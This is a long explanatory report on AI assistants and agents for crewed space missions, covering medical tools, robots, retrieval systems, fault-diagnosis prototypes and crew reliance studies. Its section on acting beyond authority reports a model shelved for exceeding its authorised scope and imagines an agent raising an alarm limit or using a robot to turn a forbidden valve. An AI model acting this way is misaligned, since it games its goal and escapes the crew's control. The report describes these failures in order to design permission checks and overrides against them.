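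Step-by-step guidance may work better than open conversation. Jassal and colleagues describe a NASA study in which people with no experience performed abdominal ultrasound scans by following instructions overlaid on their view of the patient. They also recommend EZResus, an app that guides emergency staff through resuscitation, calculates drug doses and works without an internet connection. These tools are less flexible than a conversation, but the user has fewer chances to leave out something important. They help only once someone has recognised which procedure the patient needs.

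### The robot and the medical bag

A crew of four may have few people free to carry out medical advice. In October 2026, news reports described a robot that Google and NASA are developing to help with medical care and ordinary chores. According to Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot que podría acompañar a los astronautas en sus viajes a Marte* (2026), it would organise tools, move equipment and help with simple ultrasound scans. The robot practises its movements in a virtual environment, and its trained models can run on small local computers instead of servers on Earth.

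In one planned use, an astronaut has severe back pain that might come from a kidney stone. The robot would fetch the ultrasound machine and help position it, and the medical officer would study the images and decide on treatment.

So far the robot has done a much simpler task, finding and moving a medical bag. TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions* reports that it succeeded in 85% of laboratory trials. TechRadar notes that this doesn't show whether the robot can reliably help with an examination or an emergency. The article also doesn't give the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 17 out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 64% and 95%, compared with about 79% to 89% if it succeeded in 170 out of 200.

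A medical task also consists of many steps. If the robot had to find the bag, bring it over, take out the probe and hold it in place, and each step worked 85% of the time independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 52% of the time. A robot that can't find the bag wastes a minute if another astronaut is free to get it, but one that swings the bag into a patient could cause an injury. The bag also drifts and turns in weightlessness instead of staying where somebody puts it, as it would in a laboratory on Earth.

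Surgical robots have done more delicate work, though under close human control. In an undersea habitat, a surgeon remotely guided an ultrasound probe and chose a target in a simulated blood vessel, and the robot then inserted the needle by itself. Full remote control is less practical, since tying one surgical knot on another undersea mission took 10 minutes with a signal delay like that between Earth and the Moon. In 2024, a robot called MIRA cut rubber bands on the space station, both by itself and under remote control. Khanna and colleagues conclude that robotic surgery is not yet ready for space missions.

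### Medicine for bodies in weightlessness

Almost everything doctors know about illness, and so almost everything a medical language model learns, comes from patients on Earth, and some of it doesn't apply in space. On Earth, a doctor can check for internal bleeding by inserting a tube through the wall of the abdomen and washing out the space inside. When researchers tried this on pigs during flights that produce short periods of weightlessness, the bowel floated towards the front of the abdomen, where the tube could puncture it, and they judged the procedure unsafe. An assistant trained mostly on ordinary textbooks might still recommend it.

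In weightlessness, surface tension usually holds blood in a dome over the wound, rather than letting it float around and hide the injury as researchers had feared. Surgeons sutured about as well in weightlessness as on the ground, though more slowly, as long as they, the patient and the instruments were all strapped down.

There is little evidence, however, of how well an astronaut with 40 hours of training could operate on a crewmate, or how the patient's wound would heal. Parabolic flights give only 20 to 25 seconds of weightlessness at a time. The only surgery in space has been on rodents, during a Space Shuttle mission, and the surgeons were a physician and a veterinarian with almost two years of special training.

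More data from the crew's own sensors will not fill this gap quickly. Suppose 300 astronauts took a drug on long missions and none had a bad reaction. By the "rule of three", the true risk could still be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. The assistant should therefore show whether its advice rests on evidence from space or only from Earth, so the medical officer can start with a smaller dose or watch the patient more closely.

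### One patient's treatment and everybody's supplies

The best treatment may be impossible because the crew has no scanner, surgeon or suitable drug. An assistant should recommend the best treatment available on board, which requires an accurate inventory. If people take painkillers without logging them, the assistant may plan a week of treatment with a supply that runs out on the fourth day.

Fully treating one patient could leave the crew too little medicine for the next. In a hypothetical case, the ship has 40 doses of its strongest antibiotic. The first patient has a 95% chance of recovery with a full course of 28 doses, which leaves 12, and an 85% chance with a short course of 12 doses, which leaves 28. A later patient with a more dangerous infection would have a 90% chance with 28 doses but only 50% with 12.

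The short course costs the first patient 10 percentage points, and it would give a later patient 40. If recovery counts equally for both, saving the doses is worthwhile only when

chance of a later patient × 0.40 > 0.10,

which means a chance above 25%. Early in a three-year mission the crew might reasonably keep a reserve, and near the end it should use what it has. The arithmetic is simple enough for conventional software. It is much harder to know the real probabilities, or to tell a sick crewmate that they are getting less than the full treatment.

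Some treatments also affect the habitat's oxygen supply and air. An oxygen mask supplying 10 litres a minute uses 14,400 litres a day, about as much as 23 healthy people consume, and most of it escapes into the cabin. In the 100-cubic-metre cabin from the leak example, with four people aboard and no other oxygen supply running, a day of this treatment would raise the oxygen level from 21% to about 29%, and a fire would burn much faster. The assistant would need data on the cabin air as well as the patient, or the air-control software would need data on the mask.

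Caring for a patient also takes up crew time. If one astronaut is ill and another stays at the bedside, a crew of four has two left to run the ship. A crew shouldn't have to invent rules for rationing care while a friend is in pain. Before launch, when nobody knows who the first patient will be, it could agree with its doctors on how much of each drug to hold back, when to release it and who decides.

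## AI agents as coordinators of a response

An oxygen mask that slowly enriches the cabin air creates a fire risk that the medical software and the air-control software might each miss if they rely only on their own data. If engineers foresee such a combination of events, they can write a rule for it and test it before launch. An AI agent could help with combinations that nobody foresaw, because it can gather information from several systems and from people, then choose what to check next.

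### What an agent adds to fault software

If the oxygen level in a cabin rises above its safe limit, FDIR software can sound an alarm and close the main oxygen valve. But if the oxygen comes from a mask with its own bottle, the level keeps rising, and the software has no other response prepared.

An agent could ask the crew whether anyone is using oxygen. If somebody answers that Tom has been on the mask since breakfast, a language model can extract the oxygen source and start time from this and compare them with the telemetry. The agent could also look up how to ventilate the module during oxygen treatment and send a robot to check the bottle for a leak. Conventional software could do this only if engineers had prepared for this exact case.

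Most of these systems find procedures using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches stored documents and gives the best passages to a language model along with the question. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (Belo, Guimarães and Soares, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 60 questions about European space missions. The model answered 56 correctly when given the right passage mixed with four irrelevant ones, but only 3 without any passage.

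A crew could expect fewer correct answers, because its software would first have to find the right passage. Three of the four errors occurred because the passage didn't name the mission in the question. One passage gave the size of a solar array, but the model's answer was that the passage didn't mention the spacecraft. Software usually cuts long documents into short pieces, which can separate a heading from the text below it. In a habitat procedure, the instruction "close valve 3" could be separated in the same way from the heading that identifies the module.

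The French space agency, CNES, has combined these abilities in an assistant called AMAIA, which a crew tried during an analog mission at the Mars Desert Research Station. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simple program handles routine commands, such as turning on a greenhouse light, in under 0.2 seconds. It passes anything it can't classify confidently to a language model, which calls a tool, uses the result to choose the next step, and repeats this until it has an answer. The tools include habitat sensors, manuals, a rover and the crew's smartwatches, and the design needs no connection to Earth.

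### From alarm to verification

In October 2026 Lopez-Francos and colleagues described a prototype whose agent has much narrower powers. The prototype's language models run on one desktop computer. A small robot called Reachy Mini speaks with the crew, and a mobile robot called MARS inspects equipment. The demonstration was set on the way to Mars and involved an event like the false ammonia alarm of 2015.

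| Step | What happened in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Event | Artificial telemetry triggered an ammonia alarm |
| Ranked hypotheses | Diagnostic software ranked a real leak, a faulty reading and a harmless temperature disturbance |
| Permitted information-gathering action | The agent questioned the crew, then requested a robot inspection |
| Checked evidence | The robot returned a photograph and a simulated ammonia reading, and separate software checked them |
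| Revised ranking | A faulty reading moved to the top of the list |
| Crew-authorised action | The crew approved a reset of the mock instrument, and a fixed program carried it out |
| Independent verification | The telemetry returned to normal, and a separate input reported no ammonia |

The design lets conventional software start the emergency response by stopping the ventilation, a pre-authorised action, while the agent begins its questions. The agent first confirms that everyone is in the safe area, then asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or strange equipment behaviour before leaving. The system stores each answer in its original words and in a structured form.

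The agent can gather evidence only through a fixed list of actions, and other software checks each request before it runs. In the demonstration, this software rejected the option of sending a person into the module. The robot's instructions specified where to go, what to measure and when to stop. The design also sets a time limit, so that if the robot gets stuck, the system reports a failure instead of waiting indefinitely.

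A clean reading beside the heat exchanger doesn't prove that the whole cabin is safe, so the crew stayed isolated while the program reset the instrument. People still decided when the crew could return. The prototype also records every request, permission and result, so controllers on Earth can review them when a link is available.

### Why the agent's powers are limited

The language model in this prototype talks to the crew, proposes the next check and explains what has changed. It does not control the record of the habitat's state, set the confidence level of a diagnosis or carry out critical actions.

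A conversation with a language model is a poor record of the habitat's condition because it may contain an early guess, a later correction and a remark about a different module, and the model may rely on the wrong one. The prototype keeps the official record in separate software, which stores the source, time, place and quality of each piece of evidence. If the model crashes or loses track, another program or a person can still read the record.

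A test by de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, helps show why a language model should not set its own confidence. They gave three models ten written anomalies from missions such as a Mars navigation network and a group of buoys on Saturn's moon Titan. For each anomaly, the models chose from a list of possible actions and stated their confidence. The researchers asked each question three times at each of two randomness settings, for 180 answers in total.

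At the less random setting, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in 8 cases out of 10, Qwen3 in 6 and DeepSeek-V3 in 5. Their average confidence was 0.84 for correct decisions and 0.82 for wrong ones, so a crew could not have used the scores to spot the errors. In one case, the clocks in a swarm of tiny satellites had drifted. Llama and Qwen chose to correct them immediately, with a confidence of 0.92, although the correction would have taken more observing time than it was worth.

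Ten questions are too few to establish how accurate the models are. Llama's true success rate on similar questions could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. None of the missions had a crew. The researchers also compared the models with a rule that always chose the most cautious action, and this rule got every question wrong. In a habitat, however, the most cautious action would often be correct. After an ammonia alarm, for example, the crew should isolate itself first.

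The models responded in 1.96 seconds on average, but they ran through a cloud service. That time is weak evidence of how fast they would run on a spacecraft's computer, though the paper treats it as evidence that such models could work on board.

The prototype leaves critical actions to conventional software because a language model might send the right reset command 99 times and reset the neighbouring unit on the hundredth. AMAIA, by contrast, lets its language model call the tool that switches off a fan. That may be acceptable for a greenhouse fan, but not for one that keeps carbon dioxide from building up around a sleeping crew.

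These limits don't make the diagnosis correct, since the real cause may still be missing from the list of hypotheses.

### When looking also changes something

The distinction between information-gathering and operational actions is useful, but some actions are both.

| Action | What it could reveal | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an astronaut what they noticed | Signs that no sensor measures | Distracts someone who is closing a hatch |
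| Send a robot through a closed hatch | Gas levels on the other side | Breaks the isolation |
| Reset a data unit | Whether the unit caused the alarm | May stop a pump or erase evidence |
| Switch off a pump for a minute | Whether the pump causes a vibration | Reduces cooling |

Lopez-Francos and colleagues avoid the hatch problem by assuming that a small flying robot is already in the isolated module. They also treat resetting the data unit as an operational action, even though it helps with the diagnosis. Engineers should classify an action by the most harmful change it could cause, whatever the agent's reason for requesting it.

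Even a harmless inspection takes time, and if it needs ten minutes and the fault will cause irreversible harm in eight, the crew has to act without the result. An inspection is also little use if the crew would do the same thing whatever the result. In the ammonia scenario, the inspection was useful because a clean reading made resetting the instrument a sensible next step, while a high reading would have made the reset a waste of time.

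### The limits of one demonstration

The prototype completed one demonstration run. The alarm, the ammonia reading and the faulty instrument were artificial. The robot physically drove to its target and took a photograph, but it did so on the ground, so the run did not test flight in weightlessness. The paper also describes a case involving a loose, dusty power connector at a lunar base, which the demonstration did not include.

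The run confirmed that the components could exchange messages in the right order. Lopez-Francos and colleagues measured no improvement in diagnosis or crew performance, and they left testing with missing, late and conflicting evidence for future work.

A real leak would be a more informative test than another false alarm, because a system that always blamed the instrument would also have reached the right answer in the demonstration. Researchers could mix real and false alarms and compare crews using the agent with crews using a good checklist. If the checklist crews did equally well, the agent would have added complexity without a benefit.

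### What has flown and what has not

Language models have already run on the International Space Station, but not as coordinators of an emergency response. Space Llama was designed to help astronauts search documents and plan maintenance, and had no autonomous control (Mousist, 2025, *ASTREA*). A later system, ASTREA, ran in September 2025 on a computer mounted outside the station. Its language model adjusted one setting of another AI program, which kept the computer's processors busy without letting them overheat. ASTREA did not advise a crew or control life-support equipment.

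*NealAI*, by Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, describes a July 2025 experiment in which a station crew member controlled four robots in a simulated Martian landscape in Germany. The astronaut could type questions about the robots, the control screen and the day's tasks to the NealAI assistant, whose model ran on the ground. The assistant sorted each question into one of five categories, retrieved the matching information and wrote an answer.

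The astronaut asked five prepared questions in his own words and received accurate answers, then spent a few minutes asking whatever he liked. On a scale from 0 to 6, he gave the assistant 3 for its knowledge of the mission and 5 for its help with general information. In a larger test on the ground, one of the researchers judged 76% of 387 answers correct. The assistant had to find information about robots that were working normally or had known problems, which is easier than diagnosing an unexplained fault.

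*Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) simulated a base using 93 software agents, with no real crew or equipment. Of these agents, 71 filled human roles such as commander or surgeon, and 22 represented equipment such as an airlock or reactor. They ran through each of 13 scripts, including a habitat leak, 20 times for every way of organising the team. A run's failure count combined equipment that nobody could control, broken safety rules and missing parts of the final plan.

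When the agents voted on proposals, average failures per run fell from 0.10 to 0.01 in the emergency script but rose from 0.05 to 0.30 in the daily operations script. Wang concludes that voting helps in some situations and not in others, which is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. An average of whole-number counts over 20 runs must be a multiple of 0.05, so 0.01 cannot be the plain average the paper describes. The emergency script also averaged 0.10 failures in one part of the study and 0.25 in another, under what appear to be identical settings, and that difference is larger than the apparent benefit of voting.

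The simulation also leaves out physics, sensor noise and the communication delay to Earth. In the leak script, the agents must write an isolation plan, a search procedure and a repair procedure. The software can check that the required parts are there, but it does not calculate whether the plan would keep air in the habitat.

| System or test | Where it took place | What was real | What was simulated or absent |
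|---|---|---|---|
| ASTREA | In orbit | A computer and its changing temperature | No crew or life support |
| NealAI | Astronaut in orbit, model on the ground | The astronaut and four robots | The Martian setting; no emergency |
| AMAIA | Analog mission on Earth | The crew | The mission to Mars |
| October 2026 prototype | On the ground | Two robots | The alarm, gas reading and fault |
| Ten-anomaly test | Cloud service | The models' answers | All missions and anomalies |
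| Agent Mars | Text simulation | The agents' messages | The base, crew and equipment |

### False statements that sound right

A language model can write an invented answer as fluently as a correct one. When the astronaut using NealAI asked which robot could move fastest, the assistant wrongly named Bert, a small four-legged robot. When he later asked about Bert's speed, it correctly replied that it had no such information, so it had no basis for its earlier answer. He also asked how to realign the overlays on his screen, and the assistant misclassified the question and invented an answer.

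Retrieval reduces this problem only if the software finds the right information. In the ground test, when NealAI chose the wrong category, it still answered 43% of questions correctly because its instructions contained some general facts. For questions about the control screen, that figure was 5%.

Knestel and colleagues also had the model check whether each answer was relevant to the mission. The check could not verify that an answer was true, and in one test it wrongly blocked 89 of 3,520 questions, about one in 40. An astronaut whose question was wrongly blocked in an emergency would have to rephrase it and try again.

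A safer interface would show the passage or sensor reading behind each claim. Conventional software could compare any number in the answer with the source. Neither measure would catch every error, because a model can draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine passage.

### A lost or outdated picture

An agent can also reason correctly from information that is no longer true. In ASTREA, the language model took from about 40 seconds to more than 8 minutes to reply during ground tests. The station's temperature conditions change quickly because each 90-minute orbit has about 45 minutes of sunlight and 45 of darkness. In the first orbital experiment, the model reviewed the data every 15 minutes, and some of its advice was out of date when it took effect. The computer exceeded its temperature limit 82 times on average, compared with 66 without the language model.

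Mousist then matched the reviews to the 90-minute orbit, since one orbit tends to resemble the next, and the average fell to 22. Each average seems to come from only about three runs, and the results varied widely, so the earlier increase from 66 to 82 could easily be chance. The drop to 22 is more convincing, but it depended on a repeating cycle. With a spreading fire or a growing leak, an agent would have no earlier orbit to learn from.

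Scheduled commands carry a similar risk. AMAIA can accept an instruction to switch off a fan in 20 minutes. If smoke has damaged another fan by then, the crew may need the first one to keep running. The software should check conditions again just before acting, as it would with a late command from Earth.

Keeping more of the conversation in the model's input makes that input longer, and Knestel and colleagues found that longer inputs reduced the quality of NealAI's answers. They therefore prevented it from using earlier messages. Without those messages, the assistant could not identify which robot the astronaut meant when he asked, "And how fast is that?" A separate record of the habitat reduces this trade-off, because the agent can retrieve current facts without rereading the whole conversation.

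### Errors that pass between agents

Suppose an astronaut says that nobody could smell ammonia with their masks on. One agent shortens this to "no ammonia smell", and another reads the summary and reports that the crew found no ammonia. Each step sounds reasonable, but together the agents have turned missing evidence into evidence against a leak. If the original words are stored, someone who checks them can find the mistake.

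The agents may also count one observation twice. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a leak, and a crew without masks would report no smell in 30% of leaks and 95% of false alarms. One report of no smell reduces the chance of a leak to about 7%. If a second agent enters the same report as a new observation, the calculated chance falls to about 2%, although there is no new evidence. Recording the source of each observation lets software recognise the duplicate.

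Majority voting, which de Curtò and colleagues recommend, may not help much. If their three models made independent errors at the measured rates, a majority would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model alone. The errors were not independent in the drifting-clocks case, where two models confidently made the same mistake and would have outvoted the third. Asking one model repeatedly is no better, because at the less random setting almost 99% of repeated answers matched the majority answer, including when it was wrong.

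### A smaller model on board

The best models on Earth run in large data centres, but a ship has limited power, cooling and computer memory. NealAI used a model with 24 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, that model would need about 12 gigabytes of memory, and one with a trillion parameters would need about 500. ASTREA had much less computing power, so it used a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single processor core.

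Small models can have trouble using extra information. Knestel and colleagues tested how well NealAI sorted questions with and without a description of the selected robot and its current state in its instructions. With the description, NealAI correctly sorted 74% of questions about specific robot actions, up from 48%, but 71% of questions about controlling a robot directly, down from 90%. The researchers suspect that the model's size was part of the problem, but they had not yet tested a larger one.

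Small models are improving, and a crewed ship could carry a better computer than ASTREA had. The gap between small and leading models still matters when people cite a leading model's results to justify relying on a smaller one. Engineers need to test the exact model that will fly, on the computer that will run it, and repeat the tests after any update. When a fault develops over several hours, the crew can also send the record to Earth, where people and larger models can check the onboard agent's reasoning.

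### Acting beyond the authority given

An agent may pursue its goal in ways that people didn't authorise, and more capable models have not removed this risk. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

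In a habitat, an agent told to end a high-temperature alarm might raise the alarm limit instead of cooling the equipment. A control system that gives the agent no way to change the limit protects against this better than written instructions do. The prototype by Lopez-Francos and colleagues uses separate software to check permissions, so the agent can't approve its own requests. It also can't declare an anomaly resolved without a suitable measurement and human approval.

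Even if an agent isn't allowed to close a valve, it could send a robot to "inspect" the valve, and the robot's arm could turn the handle. The robot's own software therefore has to limit the robot to moving and taking measurements. The crew also needs a way to override both the agent and the robot, and the override should not depend on either of them.

### Why a long task is not a safe task

Some of the best-known measurements of AI progress are based on how long a task a model can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16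 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 METR posted figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but does not consider them robust.

A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail about half of the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can safely run a habitat for 16 hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter, but a model that fails one task in five would still be far too unreliable for life support.

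At the station's average rate, a three-year mission would have 5.1 urgent anomalies. Suppose the crew relied entirely on an agent that handled each one correctly with probability s, independently of the others. The expected number of failures would be 5.1 × (1 − s), and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−5.1 × (1 − s)).

| Success rate per anomaly | Chance of at least one failure in three years |
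|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 99% | 5% |
| 99.8% | 1% |

Not every failure would be fatal, and the crew might notice a mistake in time. But the agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% to keep the chance of any failure to 1%, and METR's 50% and 80% horizons don't measure performance at that level.

METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Extending that curve to higher success rates gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 3.2-hour tasks. The same curve would put its success rate at 99% for tasks of about 5 minutes and 99.9% for tasks of about 20 seconds. The exact values are unreliable because 99% and 99.9% are far from the success rates that METR reports.

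METR's tasks also differ from those in a habitat. They are mostly software tasks with a clear way to score the result, and a failed attempt does no lasting damage. In a habitat, the evidence may be incomplete, the equipment may be changing while the agent works, and a wrong command may leave no chance to try again.

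## How crews come to rely too much or too little on the system

Appropriate reliance means following an agent's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A wrong command does no harm if someone in the crew notices the mistake and refuses to carry it out, but a crew that also refuses correct advice gains nothing from having the agent.

| | Crew follows the advice | Crew rejects the advice |
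|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Too little reliance: the crew throws away a correct answer |
| Advice is wrong | Too much reliance: the crew acts on a mistake | Appropriate rejection, though the crew still has to find the real cause |

How much people rely on a system in practice can differ from how much they feel they can trust it. An exhausted astronaut may follow an assistant she distrusts because she has no energy to check its advice.

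### A team that does worse than its assistant

Suppose an assistant handles familiar faults well and unfamiliar ones poorly. Suppose also that a sceptical crew uses it for 100 familiar faults, and a trusting crew uses it for 100 unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar faults, sceptical crew | Unfamiliar faults, trusting crew |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone would be right | 90 | 40 |
| Crew alone would be right | 70 | 60 |
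| Right advice the crew follows | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong advice the crew rejects | 8 of 10 | 10 of 60 |
| Real cause found after rejecting wrong advice | 4 | 5 |
| Team is right | 74 | 45 |

The sceptical crew gets 74 right but would have got 90 by always following the assistant's recommendations. The trusting crew gets 45 right but would have got 60 without the assistant.

In general, let a be the share of advice that is right, F the share of right advice the crew follows, J the share of wrong advice it rejects, and q its chance of finding the real cause after rejecting wrong advice. If each fault has only one correct diagnosis, then

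team's success rate = aF + (1 − a)Jq.

A crew that becomes more suspicious of the system rejects more of its wrong advice but usually also follows less of its right advice. To improve on both, the crew needs evidence that distinguishes right advice from wrong, such as a reading from a second sensor.

How often a crew follows advice does not show whether its reliance is appropriate. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and the crew follows a random 80% of its advice, the crew would reject right advice in 16 cases out of 100 and follow wrong advice in another 16.

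### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

Researchers at Texas A&M University built Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant for faults in life-support equipment. It detects readings outside their normal range, matches the pattern to a known fault and displays the procedure for fixing it. Most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a database that links each piece of equipment to its possible faults and their remedies. Selva, Josan and colleagues report in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* that the graph had several hundred entries and links, taken largely from procedures used in NASA's HERA habitat.

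Josan, Dutta and colleagues tested Daphne-AT on 12 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and an average age of about 25 (*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*). Each person worked alone in a virtual model of HERA and tried to resolve five faults with the assistant and five without it.

| | With Daphne-AT | Without | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
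| Workload score | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situational awareness score | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

Participants also resolved the faults faster with the assistant. It may have slightly improved their situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what was likely to happen next, but the difference in scores narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The experiment shows that inexperienced people can benefit from good advice, but it provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice because Daphne-AT hardly gave any. In an interview transcript published by the podcast network TWiT, Daniel Selva, who led the research, said that the team did not vary the assistant's accuracy in these experiments and that it was right nearly every time. A participant who obeyed it without thinking would have done very well. More than 70% of the participants judged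 the assistant reliable and trustworthy, and they were correct, but the same trust could have been disastrous with a less accurate one.

Even with nearly perfect advice, participants failed to resolve about one fault in five. They may have rejected the advice, run out of time or made a mistake in the procedure. The average doesn't separate these causes, although each needs a different remedy.

### Why the benefit disappeared in HERA

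The team then tested Daphne-AT on crews living in HERA for 45 days at a time. Selva and colleagues describe the design used in the first mission, in late 2021. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, again with the assistant for half of them.

Texas A&M Engineering reported that the assistant made no significant difference to how long HERA crews took to resolve faults, and Selva said that the team had not seen the strong benefit it found in the laboratory. The show notes for the interview, This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025), describe the results with experienced crews as "mixed".

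Selva and colleagues had been more optimistic in an early summary, written when only one HERA crew had finished. They reported that all results so far showed significant improvements. If that included the HERA crew as well as the laboratory volunteers, the later missions did not support it.

Selva's most convincing explanation is that people working without the assistant had different aids in the two settings. In the laboratory, they had to search a manual of about 10 pages under time pressure. In HERA, they had an emergency chart, a one-page table modelled on those used for the International Space Station, which lists the signs of each fault beside the cause and the procedure. For example, high carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity might indicate a failed carbon dioxide remover.

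For a known fault, Daphne-AT works much like the chart, since both match a pattern of readings to a list. The assistant is much faster than searching a manual, but not much faster than glancing at the chart. Selva suspects that a chart is good enough, and perhaps faster, for simple or recurring faults, and that an assistant is more useful for complex or unknown ones.

The HERA data could test his explanation. If complexity is what matters, the assistant should have helped more with the harder faults that crews tackled together than with the simpler ones that crew members tackled alone. The comparison would be imperfect, because crews facing the harder faults had also had more practice and could help each other.

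The HERA crews, which included engineers, pilots and nurses, were also older and more experienced than the students in the laboratory. They had weeks to learn the equipment and the assistant, while the students had about two hours. Someone who can already recognize a failed carbon dioxide remover gains less from an assistant that points out the failure.

*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the assistant's speech recognition also worked much worse in the HERA habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. The researchers had to add a special dictionary for words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too". The assistant also needed a wake word so that crew members could start a conversation while their hands were busy with equipment. The team eventually dropped the natural-language interface for that series of missions. When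 advice is awkward to get, people may ignore it even if it is good.

Chance may also explain the result. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, reports 16 people in four missions, while Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews of four, or 32 people. Either sample is small enough that a modest benefit or harm could go undetected, and the university's article gives no estimate of the size of the effect.

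The HERA result is still the more relevant of the two for a real crew, which would have long training and a good chart. It suggests that engineers should compare any new assistant with the best simple tool available. The Austrian Space Forum (OeWF) made a broader comparison during its AMADEE-24 analog mission. Crew members looked after a simulated photobioreactor, a tank of living cells, under four conditions, including no support, an AI chatbot and contact with human mission support.

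### Trust scores and a run of right answers

Josan measured trust with a standard questionnaire. The average score was 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 when HERA crew members worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a group. The 4.7-point difference between the laboratory and crew members working alone is weak evidence that experts trusted the assistant less than novices did, because it has a standard error of about 4.1 points and could easily be chance. Selva also said that the two groups did not differ significantly.

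Individuals differed more. Selva recalled that a couple of commercial pilots, at least one of whom was also the mission's commander, were more reluctant than others to use the assistant. They felt responsible for the outcome and wanted to keep control. A reluctant crew avoids some wrong advice but also misses some right advice, so whether reluctance helps depends on how often the assistant is wrong.

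In most cases trust grew quickly, as one would expect when the assistant keeps being right, but a short run of right answers is weak evidence of reliability. In the design that Selva and colleagues describe, each crew member used the assistant in six scored scenarios. An assistant that is right only 61% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right. In later studies the researchers deliberately varied the assistant's accuracy, and trust rose and fell with it. Trust can adjust this way only if people find out that the assistant was wrong, and in a real habitat they may not find out until the equipment fails.

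### When the assistant is unsure

Showing people how uncertain advice is can help them decide when to follow it. Dutta, Josan and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with simulated spacecraft faults (*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, 2026). Each participant completed two sessions. In one, the assistant gave basic explanations, with the likelihood of each diagnosis in words. In the other, it gave advanced explanations, with numbers and a detailed justification. Both sessions included some faults with a fairly clear diagnosis and some without.

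Participants performed significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations were particularly effective in those cases. This makes sense, because when one diagnosis is much more likely than the others, the crew will do nearly the same thing whether or not they know the reasons for it. When a clogged filter and a faulty sensor are almost equally likely, the crew can use the readings that support each one to decide what to check next.

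The advanced explanations added both numbers and reasons, so we can't tell from the comparison which helped. Reasons seem more useful to me in a case like the clogged filter, because a crew member can check the filter but not a probability. A detailed justification can also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, particularly if a language model wrote it.

Uncertain advice also differs from wrong advice, because an assistant that puts two causes at 50% each gives the crew a reason to investigate, while one that puts the wrong cause at 95% gives them a reason to stop. The confidence scores that de Curtò and colleagues recorded would not have helped a crew decide when to keep investigating, since they hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

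Stated uncertainty helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many cases. If 16 out of 20 such diagnoses were right, the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. Engineers could narrow that range by running thousands of simulated faults before launch, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fault they simulated, and calibration is likely to be worst for faults nobody foresaw.

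The first version of Daphne-AT also could not take in anything the crew noticed, a weakness that probabilities could not fix. If an astronaut could see that the filter was clean, she had to combine that fact with the assistant's diagnosis herself. In 2022 Dutta and colleagues were developing a version that would ask the crew to inspect the filter and then update its diagnosis. This should make good advice more common, and it gives the crew a reason to look at the equipment instead of the screen.

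### Why good automation leaves people unprepared

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and the least practice. Engineers automate the jobs they understand well enough to program, so people have to handle whatever the software can't, after long periods of doing very little.

Suppose a habitat has one minor fault a week, or 156 in three years. If software resolves 95% of them, the crew handles about eight, or two for each of four astronauts. Those eight would also be the most unusual. Without the software, each astronaut would handle about 39 faults, most of them easy, and so would have practised before meeting a hard one. Losing an ability through lack of use is called skill decay.

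Loss of vigilance has a similar cause. People find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. If software missed 2% of the 5.1 urgent anomalies expected in a three-year mission, the chance of at least one missed anomaly would be about 10%. In about nine missions out of ten, an astronaut who watched the displays throughout would never find an urgent anomaly that the software had missed. Better software would make watching even duller because there would be fewer missed anomalies to find.

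Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without checking other evidence. It leads people to replace a working pump because the system reports a fault, or to do nothing about a real problem because no alarm has sounded. In NASA's 2013 training exercise, the ammonia alarm was disabled, and a crew that took its silence to mean the air was clean would have stayed where it was.

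Crews that accept advice without checking it are sometimes making reasonable use of their time. If an assistant is right 98% of the time and a proper check takes 20 minutes, the crew will spend an average of almost 17 hours on checks for every mistake it finds. A busy crew won't check every piece of advice, and it shouldn't. It makes more sense to decide in advance which advice always needs independent evidence, based on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a crew can follow a suggestion about a greenhouse light without checking it, but should seek independent evidence before switching off a cooling loop, however reliable the assistant has been.

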